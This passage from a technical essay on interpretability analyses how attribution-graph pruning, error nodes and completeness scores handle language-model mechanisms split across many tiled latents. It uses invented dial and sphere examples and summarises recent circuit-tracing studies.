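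The cumulative threshold can't remove this mechanism completely. The five other nodes hold only 0.60 of the influence, so even if every piece of the mechanism ranks below them, 0.20 of it can fit before the running total reaches 80%. Less survives if the pieces don't fill that 0.20 exactly. With five pieces of 0.08, only two fit, and the mechanism keeps 40% of its influence instead of half. Any mechanism whose pieces all rank below everything else keeps at most its share of the influence minus 0.20, and nothing if its share is 0.20 or less. But splitting the mechanism expands the graph from four nodes to 25, even though the computation is the same. It also keeps all five other nodes in the graph, whereas two of them are pruned when the mechanism is a single latent.

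Keeping a fixed number of nodes or using an absolute threshold tends to lose a strong mechanism with many parts, while a cumulative threshold tends to inflate the graph. A cumulative threshold can also lose a weak mechanism completely. The same applies to edges. A connection with 2% of the total edge score would be easy to find as one edge, but if it were split into a hundred edges with 0.02% each, it could fall entirely within the 2% that the edge step discards.

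Another problem is that when forty latents have equal influence and only twenty fit, the choice between them is arbitrary. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that such choices can mislead, though they studied attention heads rather than latents. They compared circuits from two versions of a model that predicts the next step in a formal proof. The sets of ten top-ranked heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties between equal scores, but far less when they broke ties at random. Latents in a real tiling won't have exactly equal scores, but small differences could decide which ones a reader sees.

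Splitting a mechanism may be less likely to get it pruned in real graphs than in these examples, because influence in real graphs is very uneven. If a tenth of the nodes hold 80% of the influence, the average surviving node has 36 times as much influence as the average deleted one. A mechanism well above the cutoff can therefore split into two or three latents that all remain above it. In the second invented graph, two or three latents would also all survive the 80% cut, which would keep five or six nodes instead of four. This fits the linebreaking study, where two count latents were still visible in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt.

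A larger budget also makes the exact ranking less important. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* tested budgets of up to 800 latents and found that the differences between three gradient-based ranking methods mostly disappeared at 400 or more. A fourth method, which ranked latents by the effect of ablating each one alone, did badly at large budgets. Only about 185 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when ablated alone, so the method ranked the rest at random. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* attributes this to redundancy among the latents. It doesn't examine whether any of them tile a manifold, but overlapping tiles could produce the same result if neighbouring tiles compensate for a missing one.

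### Averaging over prompts

As in the dial and lamp examples, pooling across inputs lowers each tile's score before any pruning rule is applied. If 20 tiles are used equally often and two are active at a time, each tile's average effect is a tenth of its effect when active.

If the two active tiles each have an effect of 0.15, the family contributes 0.30 on every prompt. An absolute threshold of 0.02 keeps both tiles in the graph of any single prompt. In the pooled graph, each of the 20 tiles has a score of 0.015, so the same threshold deletes the whole family. A latent with an effect of 0.03 on every prompt survives, although the family contributes ten times as much.

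Pooling leaves the family's total at 0.30 (20 × 0.015). A cumulative threshold therefore treats the pooled family like the divided mechanisms above and will often keep part of it, but with many more nodes. A fixed-number rule may drop the family, depending on how many other latents have averages above 0.015.

Researchers could avoid this by pruning the graph for each prompt first, then keeping any latent that survives on at least one prompt. This would keep all 20 tiles, but also every latent that mattered only once. They could instead average each latent's score over only the prompts where it is active. This would restore each tile's score to 0.15, but it would do the same for a latent that was active on one prompt in a thousand.

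The problem also occurs outside tilings. In a pool of prompts about capital cities, a latent for one country will also have a low average. But each country's capital is a separate fact, so a graph without that latent omits only one case of many. Tiles all take part in the same operation, so a graph without them omits the whole operation.

### Tiles that push in opposite directions

Equal pieces have the same total influence as the undivided mechanism if they all have the same sign, but not if their signs differ, because the algorithm takes absolute values before summing.

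Suppose a latent receives edges of +3 and −2 from two tiles and an edge of +5 from another source. The tiles contribute +1 of the net input of 6, or 17%. But the algorithm uses absolute values, and the tiles account for 5 of the total of 10, so it assigns them 50% of the input. The other source's share falls from 83% to 50%. Every node upstream of the tiles also gains, because the strength of its paths depends on the tiles' shares.

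The unsigned figure is defensible for each tile by itself. Removing only the +3 tile would cut the net input from 6 to 3, so that tile does matter. But adding the two unsigned shares overstates the importance of the pair, because removing both tiles would change the input only from 6 to 5. Cancellation therefore makes a family of tiles look stronger than it is and protects it from pruning, whereas division into many small pieces has the opposite effect.

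This kind of cancellation is probably less common on a single prompt than in a pooled graph. The count latents active together in Haiku are neighbours with similar decoder directions, so their edges to a given target will usually have the same sign. Tiles with opposing directions rarely appear in the same prompt's graph unless they are active at different token positions.

Summing the signed edges of the two tiles before taking absolute values would give the correct 17% for the pair. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) do something similar in *DifFRACT* for latents that are active at several positions. They merge all the copies of a latent into one node and sum their signed edges before pruning. The drawback, they note, is that a latent that helps the target at one position and hurts it at another ends up with a small edge.

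### Losses measured in an image model

*DifFRACT* also has the most detailed measurements of what pruning removes. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model with one stream of activations for the image and another for the prompt. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one target latent in one of these streams. The edges into a latent should add up exactly to its pre-activation, apart from constant terms, so the researchers could measure how much of the total was missing after each step.

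Their pipeline uses all three rules. It ignores any contribution below an absolute threshold of 0.001, traces the inputs of at most 1,000 nodes, and then applies cumulative thresholds separately to each stream, 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. They tested it on 86 targets, 51 in the image stream and 35 in the text stream.

Before the cumulative cut, the sum of the edges differed from the true value by 7.9% on average for image targets and 5.1% for text targets. Mazur and colleagues attribute nearly all of this error to the absolute threshold. In absolute terms, the typical image target lost about 2.5 times as much as the typical text target. A likely reason is that an edge in an image graph combines contributions from about five positions, compared with about three in a text graph, so more of the contributions are small enough to fall below the threshold. The same problem occurred with the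 forty latents, but with tiles instead of positions.

The cumulative cut raised the average error by four to five percentage points, to 12.4% for image targets and 9.1% for text targets. Image graphs shrank more than text graphs, from a median of 900 nodes to 310, compared with 1,010 to 493. Mazur and colleagues explain that a few nodes dominate the influence in image graphs, while influence in text graphs is spread more evenly, so more nodes are needed to reach 80%.

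The limit on traced nodes had only a modest effect. Mazur and colleagues compared limits of 500 and 1,500 nodes on 30 targets. The larger limit increased the average size of the pruned graphs from 317 nodes to 652, but it improved the rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the results of real ablations only from 0.66 to 0.69. Their method also combines the contributions of the latents it has no room to trace into extra error nodes, so a reader can at least see how much the limit has left unexplained.

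Losses of four or five points are small for such large reductions in size, which is evidence against the idea that pruning routinely destroys the explanation. But they are averages over whole graphs, so a loss of this size could include the complete removal of a family of tiles with 4% of the input. The measure is also a net sum, in which deleted edges of opposite sign cancel. On some targets, pruning even lowered the error, which Mazur and colleagues call an artifact of the measure. How much influence a tiled family loses to pruning is unknown, because none of the studies discussed here measures it separately.

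Their ablation tests suggest another reason for caution about weak nodes. Predictions were fairly accurate for the strongest pairs of latents, but the actual effects of pairs with the same low or intermediate predicted influence could differ by a factor of ten or more. A cutoff that falls among many weak tiles would then select among them using unreliable scores.

### Other thresholds and other dictionaries

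The choice of threshold greatly changes the graph. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, computed attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and pruned each one at several settings. In a representative run, thresholds of 60% for nodes and 95% for edges left 625 edges and 78% of the unpruned graph's influence. The usual thresholds of 80% and 98% left 6,917 edges and 88% of the influence, and thresholds of 90% and 99% left 25,478 edges and 93% of the influence.

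The last 15 points of influence required about 25,000 extra edges. Some of these edges may be noise and others may be parts of a mechanism that many latents share, but we can't tell which are which from the totals.

Parekh proposes to trust the edges that appear at every setting. In this run, those are the 625 edges in the smallest graph, since the larger graphs contain all of them. He treats edges that appear at few settings and have little influence as noise, and suggests flagging those that fewer than half of the settings retain. This could misjudge a tiled mechanism, because each of its edges may be weak and appear only at the setting that keeps the most edges, even if the mechanism as a whole is strong.

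He has causal evidence that the stable part of a graph matters. Across 20 prompts, he corrupted the model's activations and restored them at the layers and positions of the stable nodes. This recovered significantly more of the correct answer than restoring comparable places elsewhere. But restoring a whole layer at one position also restores any weak latents that pruning removed there, so the test identifies important places in the model but can't show that those latents were unimportant.

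A graph's overall composition can be more stable than its list of edges. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined latents that closely match a single neuron of the original model. Across nine transcoders, the proportion of such latents in attribution graphs stayed consistent as pruning became stricter. The paper also gives a small example of splitting, in which two latents match the same Gemma 3 4B neuron equally well but respond over slightly shifted ranges.

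Parekh names the choice of dictionary as another source of uncertainty, but he varied only the thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) provides evidence about dictionaries, using SAEs on small Pythia models. These SAEs have a built-in fixed-number rule that keeps only the k latents with the highest positive encoder scores at each position, such as 16 out of 32,768, and sets the rest to zero. A latent just below the cutoff never enters the graph, so careful pruning afterwards cannot recover it.

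This cutoff is fragile. When Li switched off one latent, the selection at the next layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. He also compared SAEs that were trained with different random seeds but were otherwise identical. A graph transferred from one seed to another lost much of its content when each SAE kept only its own selected latents. The missing content was on latents just below the cutoff. Overlapping tiles with similar scores might well be lost in the same way, though Li did not look for tilings.

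The effect depends on how the dictionary selects its latents. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the total change, compared with 73 to 84% in the public SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents. Recovering the missing latents does not always improve predictions. Li built a version of the attribution graph that repeats the selection after each intervention. For one pair of SAEs, it reduced the median error in predicting the next layer's latents from 0.74 to 0.12. But it was worse than the ordinary graph at predicting how the intervention would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, because latents crossing the cutoff implied a larger change in the activations than actually occurred.

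## Error nodes and the part of a curve that latents miss

Pruning can only delete what the dictionary captures, and the rest goes into error nodes. When latents tile a curve, part of this error can belong to the same smooth map as the latents.

### Where a trace stops

The error node at one position and layer stands for the correction that the local replacement model adds there, the vector

e = y − ŷ

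where y is the true MLP output and ŷ the transcoder's reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues compute e once, on the prompt they are studying, and then hold it constant. Their 18-layer research model has MLPs in 17 layers, so a twelve-token prompt gives 204 error nodes.

A researcher explains an output by working backwards from it, asking at each node where its input came from. The search ends at an error node, because e is a recorded quantity that the local replacement model doesn't compute from anything. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the original model, e depends on the MLP's input, because both y and ŷ do, but the graph has no units that could represent this dependence.

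The errors are sizeable. The largest dictionary for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7%. Each error node combines everything the dictionary missed at that position and layer, so a reader can't tell whether it contains one unknown concept or small inaccuracies in many known ones.

Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in their case studies despite this, but they also report a graph in which error nodes hide nearly everything. The prompt, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, asks Haiku for an office macro that finds and extracts passwords. Haiku refuses, and latents related to refusal are active where its reply begins. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it's impossible to trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

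This prompt doesn't obviously involve a continuous quantity. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it is unlike typical prompts, so the dictionary probably predicts the model's activity poorly. They also say that their dictionaries are too small to have a latent for every concept the model may represent. The example therefore illustrates how much error nodes can conceal, but it isn't evidence that tiling fills them, so the case for tiling has to start from geometry.

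### Two tiles and the point between them

If two latents with decoder directions d₁ and d₂ are active, they add a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ to the reconstruction. Whatever the activations are, this sum lies in the plane that contains the origin and both directions. (The dictionary's constant offset shifts the plane, but by the same amount on every input, so it can be left out for now.)

A tiling of a flat circle centred on the origin leaves no error. Any two neighbouring tiles span the plane of the circle, and with the right activations they can reach every point on the arc between them.

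Now suppose the curve leaves the plane. As an invented example, take the circle at 45 degrees latitude on a unit sphere centred at the origin, with K tiles evenly spaced around it and each tile's decoder pointing at a spot on the circle. The plane through two neighbouring decoders and the origin cuts the sphere along the shortest route between their two spots. That route passes closer to the pole than the circle does, like a long flight between two cities at the same latitude. The active latents can therefore reconstruct points near the arc between the tiles, but not on it.

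The miss is largest midway. If φ = 180°/K is half the angle between neighbouring tiles, the distance from the midpoint of the arc to the plane is

miss = (1 − cos φ) / √(2(1 + cos²φ))

Every point on the circle has length 1, so this is also the miss as a share of the activation's norm. The miss is 17% with four tiles, 2.5% with ten and 0.6% with 20. Once the tiles are fairly close together, halving the spacing cuts the miss to about a quarter of its size.

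A third active tile would not help. Activations can't be negative, so adding another direction from the circle only pulls the reconstruction further inside it, away from the missing point. A dictionary could do better by extending its decoders slightly outside the circle, which roughly halves the largest error but creates a small one at each tile's centre. It could also reconstruct every point exactly with three latents that extend well outside the circle and enclose it. All three would be active almost everywhere, an arrangement Bhalla and colleagues call capture. But their activations would add up to 1.58 at every point, against at most 1.02 for the ten tiles, so a penalty on the sum of activations favours the tiles despite their error.

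This circle is easier to handle because it is flat, and the only complication is that its plane misses the origin. One extra latent pointing at the circle's centre, active whenever the concept is present, would reduce the rest of the problem to the flat case. If the concept were present on every input, the constant offset could do this instead. Neither method works for a curve that twists through several dimensions, like Haiku's character count.

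In the example, the reconstruction follows one plane to a decoder vector, then turns into the next plane, so its path has a corner at every tile. The small kinks in Haiku's reconstructed counting curve also lie near the decoder vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues compare that curve to a spline, a smooth curve approximated by short pieces joined end to end. But their plot shows averages for each character count, projected into six dimensions, so it can't show how much the latents miss on a single token or in other directions.

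### Thresholds that silence a weak tile

An activation threshold can cause errors even if the curve is flat. At a setting of 31, the dial latent centred on 30 should have activation 0.9 and the one centred on 40 should have 0.1. If the dictionary uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2, the weaker latent is inactive, and its missing contribution, 0.1 times its decoder vector, goes into the error node. If the decoder vectors have length 1, this error is about a tenth of the activation's norm, four times the largest error from the ten tiles on the sphere.

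At a setting of 29, the threshold instead sets the latent centred on 20 to zero, and the latent centred on 30 has activation 0.9, as it does at 31. The active latents are therefore identical at the two settings, and only the error node differs. The lamp is still slightly brighter at 31, but in the graph that difference comes from a node with no inputs. With this threshold, the same thing happens within two marks of every centre, or at about 40% of settings.

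Training could reduce the effect because it adjusts encoders, decoders and thresholds together. For example, the surviving tile might become a little stronger to compensate. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents, like those Li studied, can also drop weak tiles.

A threshold would also distort the reconstruction near decoder vectors, because only one direction is available for a short stretch around each centre. The position of the kinks in Haiku's curve therefore can't, on its own, distinguish the two explanations.

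### Fewer errors, more nodes

A coarse tiling leaves part of the computation in error nodes, where nobody can trace it. A fine tiling moves that part into latents, but a pooled graph then has more latents, each with a lower average score and a greater risk of being pruned. Going from 10 tiles to 20 on the sphere cuts the worst miss by three quarters but doubles the number of latents in the pooled graph. Similarly, lowering the threshold on the dial recovers the weak tile at 31 but adds a node and its edges to the graph for that prompt.

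The trade-off is steeper for surfaces than for curves. Halving the spacing between tiles doubles the number needed on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by eight in three dimensions.

Extra tiles can also create errors elsewhere. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary can use latents on common manifolds and leave too few for rarer concepts. If real dictionaries do the same, a finely tiled quantity would have small errors, while prompts about rare concepts would have large ones. An error node on such a prompt would then be an indirect effect of tiling, even if the prompt is unrelated to the tiled quantity.

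A single well-tiled curve probably adds little error directly. Training penalises squared error, and a miss of 2.5% of the norm is only 0.06% of the squared norm, so adding more tiles would barely reduce the penalty. Such a curve can therefore account for only a small part of the errors that Ameisen and colleagues measured. Tiling could explain much of the total only if there were many curves, coarse tilings, surfaces with several dimensions or frequent losses to thresholds.

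### Moving the quantity while the error stays put

A small error can still mislead a researcher who uses the graph to predict an intervention, because the local replacement model adds the original error back unchanged. Suppose the dial is at 31, the threshold is 0.2, and a researcher wants to know what would happen at 71. She switches off the latent centred on 30 and sets the activation of the one centred on 70 to 0.9. The true activation at 71 would also contain a tenth of the decoder vector for 80. The local replacement model instead keeps a tenth of the vector for 40 from the original error, so later latents receive a faint signal from the old dial position.

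The graph does worse on a move from 31 to 29. The active latents should not change, and the whole difference lies in the error, which the model holds fixed, so the graph predicts no effect.

On the sphere, the stale error is smaller. If the quantity moves from the midpoint between two tiles to the centre of a tile, the correct error is zero, but the model still adds the old error, which is 2.5% of the norm. If it moves to the midpoint on the opposite side of the circle, the error should point in a different direction, and the mismatch grows to about 3.6%.

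Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem when they changed Haiku's character count. They swapped average activations in the original model, which also moved the part of the curve that the latents miss.

It is harder to say how much the constant error matters in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs had assigned, so the graphs still have some use for predicting interventions despite the fixed errors. Shrinking the errors doesn't clearly help. When they compared the local replacement model with the original, larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, showed signs of slightly worse agreement in direction. They also did worse on the size of the effects many layers later, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect has more to do with the frozen normalisation. But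 these tests ablated single latents or pushed activations along single directions, and none of them moved a known quantity along its curve.

### Structure in the error

A trace that stops at error nodes may lose something important, because much of the error is predictable rather than random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations on ordinary text. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. Predicting only the error's squared length was easier, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Large and small SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

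Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that the linear map predicts and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. Wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error. As the SAEs grew, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat in some other layers. They suggest that the linear part consists largely of concepts for which the SAE has no latent yet, and that the nonlinear part comes mostly from mistakes the SAE introduces, such as slightly wrong directions or activations.

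Two further experiments support the distinction. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error did modestly worse than those trained on the linear error. They left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54%, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. When the researchers added each part of the error back to the original SAE's reconstruction inside the model, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

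The error from a tiled curve should be mostly nonlinear. If the decoders lie on the curve, the reconstruction always misses on the same side, and a linear map could correct the average shortfall. But training would tend to remove that average by moving the decoders outwards. The remaining error swings from one side of the curve to the other and back with every tile, which a linear function of the activation can't predict. The error would also stay constant in wider dictionaries if the tiling stopped getting finer, as happened with Haiku's count latents across three dictionary sizes. This fits what Engels and colleagues saw in the middle layers, but they did not look for curves, and other SAE errors could produce the same pattern.

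To improve on the encoder, they kept the decoders and the number of active latents, but chose the latents and their activations with a slower search called gradient pursuit. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear error hardly changed. If SAEs often picked the wrong latents, a better search should have reduced the nonlinear error more. The error between two tiles on a curve would remain, because no choice of activations can remove it. The error from a tile silenced by a threshold might also remain, since the search could switch that tile on only by dropping another latent.

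Any part of the error that depends linearly on the residual stream could in principle have incoming edges, because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from known sources. A trace could then continue through that part of the error. Engels and colleagues propose adding a small dense channel to SAEs for subspaces that the latents fail to learn. They also tried to predict one SAE's error from SAE reconstructions of the preceding components. These reconstructions explained up to about 10% of the total error, so using them would reconnect only a little of the graph.

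### Curvature, rare concepts and strange prompts

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested the link between error and shape more directly. They analysed 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using a formula that OpenAI researchers had fitted to one layer of a GPT-4 model:

L = A·n^−α + B

L is the reconstruction loss and n is the number of latents. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as n grows, and B is the loss that remains however large n gets. A, α and B also depend on how many latents are active. Zaher and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations at each layer occupy locally and how sharply they curve. From these measures they could predict α at layers left out of the fit, which they could not do reliably from a layer's depth alone.

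In real models, dimension and curvature change together from layer to layer, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds in which the two varied independently. The number of dimensions determined how quickly error fell with width, and curvature determined how much error was left at the largest width. This is consistent with the sphere example, where bending creates the error and the number of dimensions determines how many tiles it takes to shrink it. But the error in that example eventually vanishes as tiles are added, so curvature leaves a lasting error only if dictionaries stop refining their tilings or are too small to hold enough tiles.

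The evidence from Gemma is less direct. The researchers needed SAEs of at least three widths to estimate B, and only six layers in each model had them. The floors in those layers followed the expected order, but the researchers measured the curvature of a layer's activations as a whole, not of the curve for one concept. Like Engels and colleagues, they studied SAEs, whereas the error nodes in attribution graphs come from transcoders.

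Missing latents for rare concepts account well for the linear part of the error, which shrinks as dictionaries grow, but less well for a nonlinear part that doesn't shrink. Unusual prompts are a good explanation for the errors in the scrambled password request, where nearly every node on the scrambled words is an error node, but they can't explain the errors that Engels and colleagues measured on ordinary text. Curvature could plausibly cause some of the remaining error, but so could any other mistake in the latents' directions or activations.

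Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by averaging the error vector at each value of a known quantity, such as character count. A tiled curve should produce a pattern that repeats with the spacing of the tiles, which in Haiku is wider at high counts. A missing concept would cause errors wherever the text mentions it, and a strange prompt would cause errors throughout, but neither would produce this repeating pattern. None of the studies discussed here reports this measurement.

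## Completeness scores

Error nodes and pruning both leave part of a computation unexplained, and researchers often report a completeness score to show how much is covered. Two different measures share that name, and a graph can do well on one and badly on the other. The graph completeness score is calculated from an attribution graph and gives the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents and tokens. Circuit completeness is measured by an experiment on the model that tests whether a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task.

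### Two scores for one graph

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the graph completeness score from the shares and influences they use for pruning. For each node t, let εₜ be the share of its unsigned input that comes from error nodes, and let Iₜ be its logit influence. Output nodes have no influence in this sense, so their weight is the probability of their token. The score is then

G = Σₜ Iₜ(1 − εₜ) / Σₜ Iₜ

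with sums over latent and output nodes, the only ones that have inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives the same definition in words.

They pair it with the replacement score, the share of path strength that reaches the output from the tokens without passing through an error node. Error nodes have no inputs, so no path from a token can run through one, and the score is simply the total influence of the token embeddings:

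R = Σₑ Iₑ

where e runs over the embedding nodes.

It helps to imagine walking backwards from the output and choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends at either a token or an error node, and R is the probability that it ends at a token. The other score, G, describes a typical step of the walk, because 1 − G is the average risk that a step lands on an error node. If L = Σₜ Iₜ is the average number of steps, it follows from the definitions that

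1 − R = L(1 − G)

If two graphs have the same graph completeness score, the one with longer paths has the lower replacement score. Suppose every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes. If the tokens feed the output directly, both scores are 0.80. If every path from the tokens to the output has three steps, the completeness score is still 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

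Models refine some quantities over several layers, as Haiku does with its character count. A dictionary with separate latents for each layer represents this refinement as a chain, and each step adds some error. The replacement score therefore falls even if each layer's latents are as accurate as before.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt, using two dictionaries for their 18-layer model. One is a cross-layer transcoder, and the other is a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer.

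| Dictionary (10 million latents) | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The graph completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement scores differ by 0.24. According to the formula above, the average walk takes about 1.95 steps in the cross-layer graph and 2.86 in the per-layer graph. If walks in the per-layer graph were as short as those in the cross-layer graph, its replacement score would be about 0.57. Longer walks therefore account for roughly 0.20 of the difference, and larger errors at each step account for the rest.

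Ameisen and colleagues say the graph completeness score gives more "partial credit", while the replacement score rewards complete explanations. They also averaged both scores over 260 prompts, without pruning. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and adding latents brought large but diminishing gains.

### Splitting a latent before pruning

Neither score measures whether an unpruned graph is compact or fragmented. Suppose a dictionary replaces one latent with K latents that receive the same inputs and each supply 1/K of the original output. Each new latent has 1/K of the original influence and the same error share, so the sums in the formulas and both scores stay the same.

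Real tilings won't split a latent this neatly. A finer tiling would tend to raise both scores slightly because it leaves less for the error nodes to account for, even though a reader has more latents to recognise as one family.

Cancellation can also raise the graph completeness score even when no more of the input is explained. Suppose a latent receives +1 from an earlier latent and +1 from an error node, so half its input is explained. If two tiles replace the earlier latent and contribute +3 and −2, the net input is still 2, but the unsigned input is 6, and the error node supplies only a sixth of it. The explained share rises from 50% to 83%. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, which would give 75%, still too high.

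### Deleted nodes count as errors

Ameisen and colleagues treat deleted nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. They illustrate the effect by pruning the graph of one acronym prompt at four thresholds.

| Node threshold | Graph completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Removing the weakest nodes barely lowers the completeness score. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The first 99 nodes may have been clutter, but they could also have been parts of a mechanism that the dictionary had split into dozens of tiles, because removing each tile would also lower the score only slightly.

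For the invented graphs from the discussion of pruning, we assume that every latent feeds the output directly and gets all its input from tokens, and that pruning removes only latents. If the surviving latents supply a share k of the output's input, the replacement score is k and the graph completeness score is 2k/(1 + k).

In the first of those graphs, a cumulative threshold of 80% deletes two of the other nodes if the mechanism is a single latent, but deletes the whole mechanism if it is split into 20 latents. The replacement score is 0.80 and the graph completeness score is 0.89 in both cases. The threshold fixes how much is lost, so the scores can't show whether the graph is missing two minor nodes or its strongest mechanism.

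In the second graph, the mechanism holds 0.40 and five other nodes hold 0.12 each. The table gives the replacement score, then the graph completeness score.

| Rule | One latent of 0.40 | Four latents of 0.10 | Forty latents of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative threshold of 80% | 0.76, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.89 | 0.80, 0.89 |
| Fixed number of 5 | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.75 |

Under the cumulative threshold, the forty-latent graph scores slightly better than the single-latent graph, even though it has 25 nodes instead of four and omits half the mechanism. With a budget of five nodes, the scores fall when the mechanism splits. The model's computation is the same in all three columns, so the fall reflects how the dictionary divides the mechanism. When two dictionaries are compared at a fixed budget, the one that divides mechanisms more finely should therefore score lower, even if it reconstructs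 the model equally well.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps a budget of the 4,096 most influential latent nodes, then applies cumulative thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. When Ameisen and colleagues build a graph outward from its most influential nodes, they also count unexplored nodes as errors. A low completeness score on such a graph could come from the dictionary, the node budget or the threshold.

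*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Neuronpedia's completeness score for a subgraph as the influence-weighted fraction of incoming edges that start from grouped latents, meaning those that the pipeline has assigned to supernodes. Neuronpedia's replacement score counts only influence that flows through grouped latents. Leaving some active tiles out of the groups would therefore lower both scores, even if the dictionary had reconstructed the model's activations perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score the simplified subgraphs in their diagrams, because these often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem.

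### Testing a circuit by removing parts of the model

Circuit completeness comes from older work in which researchers look for the parts of a model that perform a particular task. Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, using sentences that the model has to finish with the right one of two names. Niels and Iván set out the definitions from that study in a critique on the forum LessWrong.

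Let M be the full model, C a circuit within it, and F a measure of performance on the task, such as accuracy. To compute F(C), researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing those activations with zeros, with averages over a dataset, or with activations from another input. The circuit is faithful if

|F(C) − F(M)|

is small, which means that the circuit alone does the task about as well as the whole model. It is complete if

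|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every set K of parts of the circuit. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model should have about the same effect. If the model copes with a loss that ruins the circuit, it must be using something the circuit lacks. With K empty, the test is the same as the test for faithfulness, so an unfaithful circuit can't be complete.

There are too many sets K to try them all. Wang and colleagues sampled them at random, chose whole categories of attention heads, or searched greedily for the set with the largest gap. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), warn that too small a sample can make the result unreliable. Like some earlier researchers, they instead remove the whole circuit from the model and check that performance on the task collapses. Marks and colleagues also judge the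 completeness of their circuits of latents by what the model can still do without them.

All these tests involve changing the model's activations and observing the effect. The graph completeness score uses no intervention, so it can't show whether the model could still perform the task without the circuit.

### When half the tiles are enough

Suppose a dictionary covers the dial with tiles of the usual width but half the usual spacing. It then has two interleaved sets of latents: ten centred on the multiples of 10 from 0 to 90, and nine centred halfway between them, from 5 to 85. Between 5 and 85, each set encodes the setting exactly. At 34, for example, the latents centred on 25 and 35 have activations of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 35 = 34. Suppose also that each set supplies half the lamp's brightness, and that the task is to say whether the lamp is more than half bright, which happens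 when the dial is above 45.

A circuit that keeps only the set of ten can look perfect. If settings are spread evenly from 5 to 85 and researchers replace each discarded latent with its average, the discarded set always contributes half of 45, or 22.5. At setting x, the brightness is x/2 + 22.5 on the dial's scale, which is above 45 exactly when x is, so the circuit gets every case right, as the full model does.

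The nine latents outside the circuit also give the right answer every time when researchers replace the circuit's latents with their averages. The circuit is perfectly faithful, yet it fails the completeness test as badly as possible. This failure would not show in its graph scores. If the dial supplied 40% of the influence in a simple graph like those above and nothing else was missing, the replacement score would be 0.80 and the graph completeness score 0.89.

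The choice of K matters too. Replacing only the latent centred on 30 with its average lowers accuracy to about 95% in the circuit and 98% in the full model, a difference that is easy to dismiss. When all ten latents are replaced, the circuit performs at chance, while the full model still makes no mistakes. Choosing whole categories, as Wang and colleagues did with attention heads, would reveal the problem only if researchers already knew which latents belonged together.

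The ablation method can also change whether a circuit is judged faithful. If researchers replace the discarded latents with zeros, the brightness is x/2 and never exceeds 42.5, so the circuit always answers "no" and is right half the time. Niels and Iván describe a similar problem with parts of a model whose output is constant but not zero.

Whether the missing half of the tiles matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who only wants to know what the model does could learn from the ten latents alone that the dial controls the lamp. But a researcher who moved those ten from a setting of 31 to 71 would see the brightness rise only to 51, because the other nine would still encode 31.

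Something similar may happen in real interventions. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set latents to negative multiples of their original activation, instead of zero, before the output changes meaningfully. They suspect their experiments capture only part of the relevant mechanisms. One example from *circuit-tracer* changes Gemma 2 2B's answer from Austin to Sacramento by multiplying the activations of Texas latents by −4 and setting California latents to ten times their original value. Missing tiles would have the same effect, but this example doesn't show that they are the cause, because U.S. states aren't a continuous quantity.

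### Common values and rare ones

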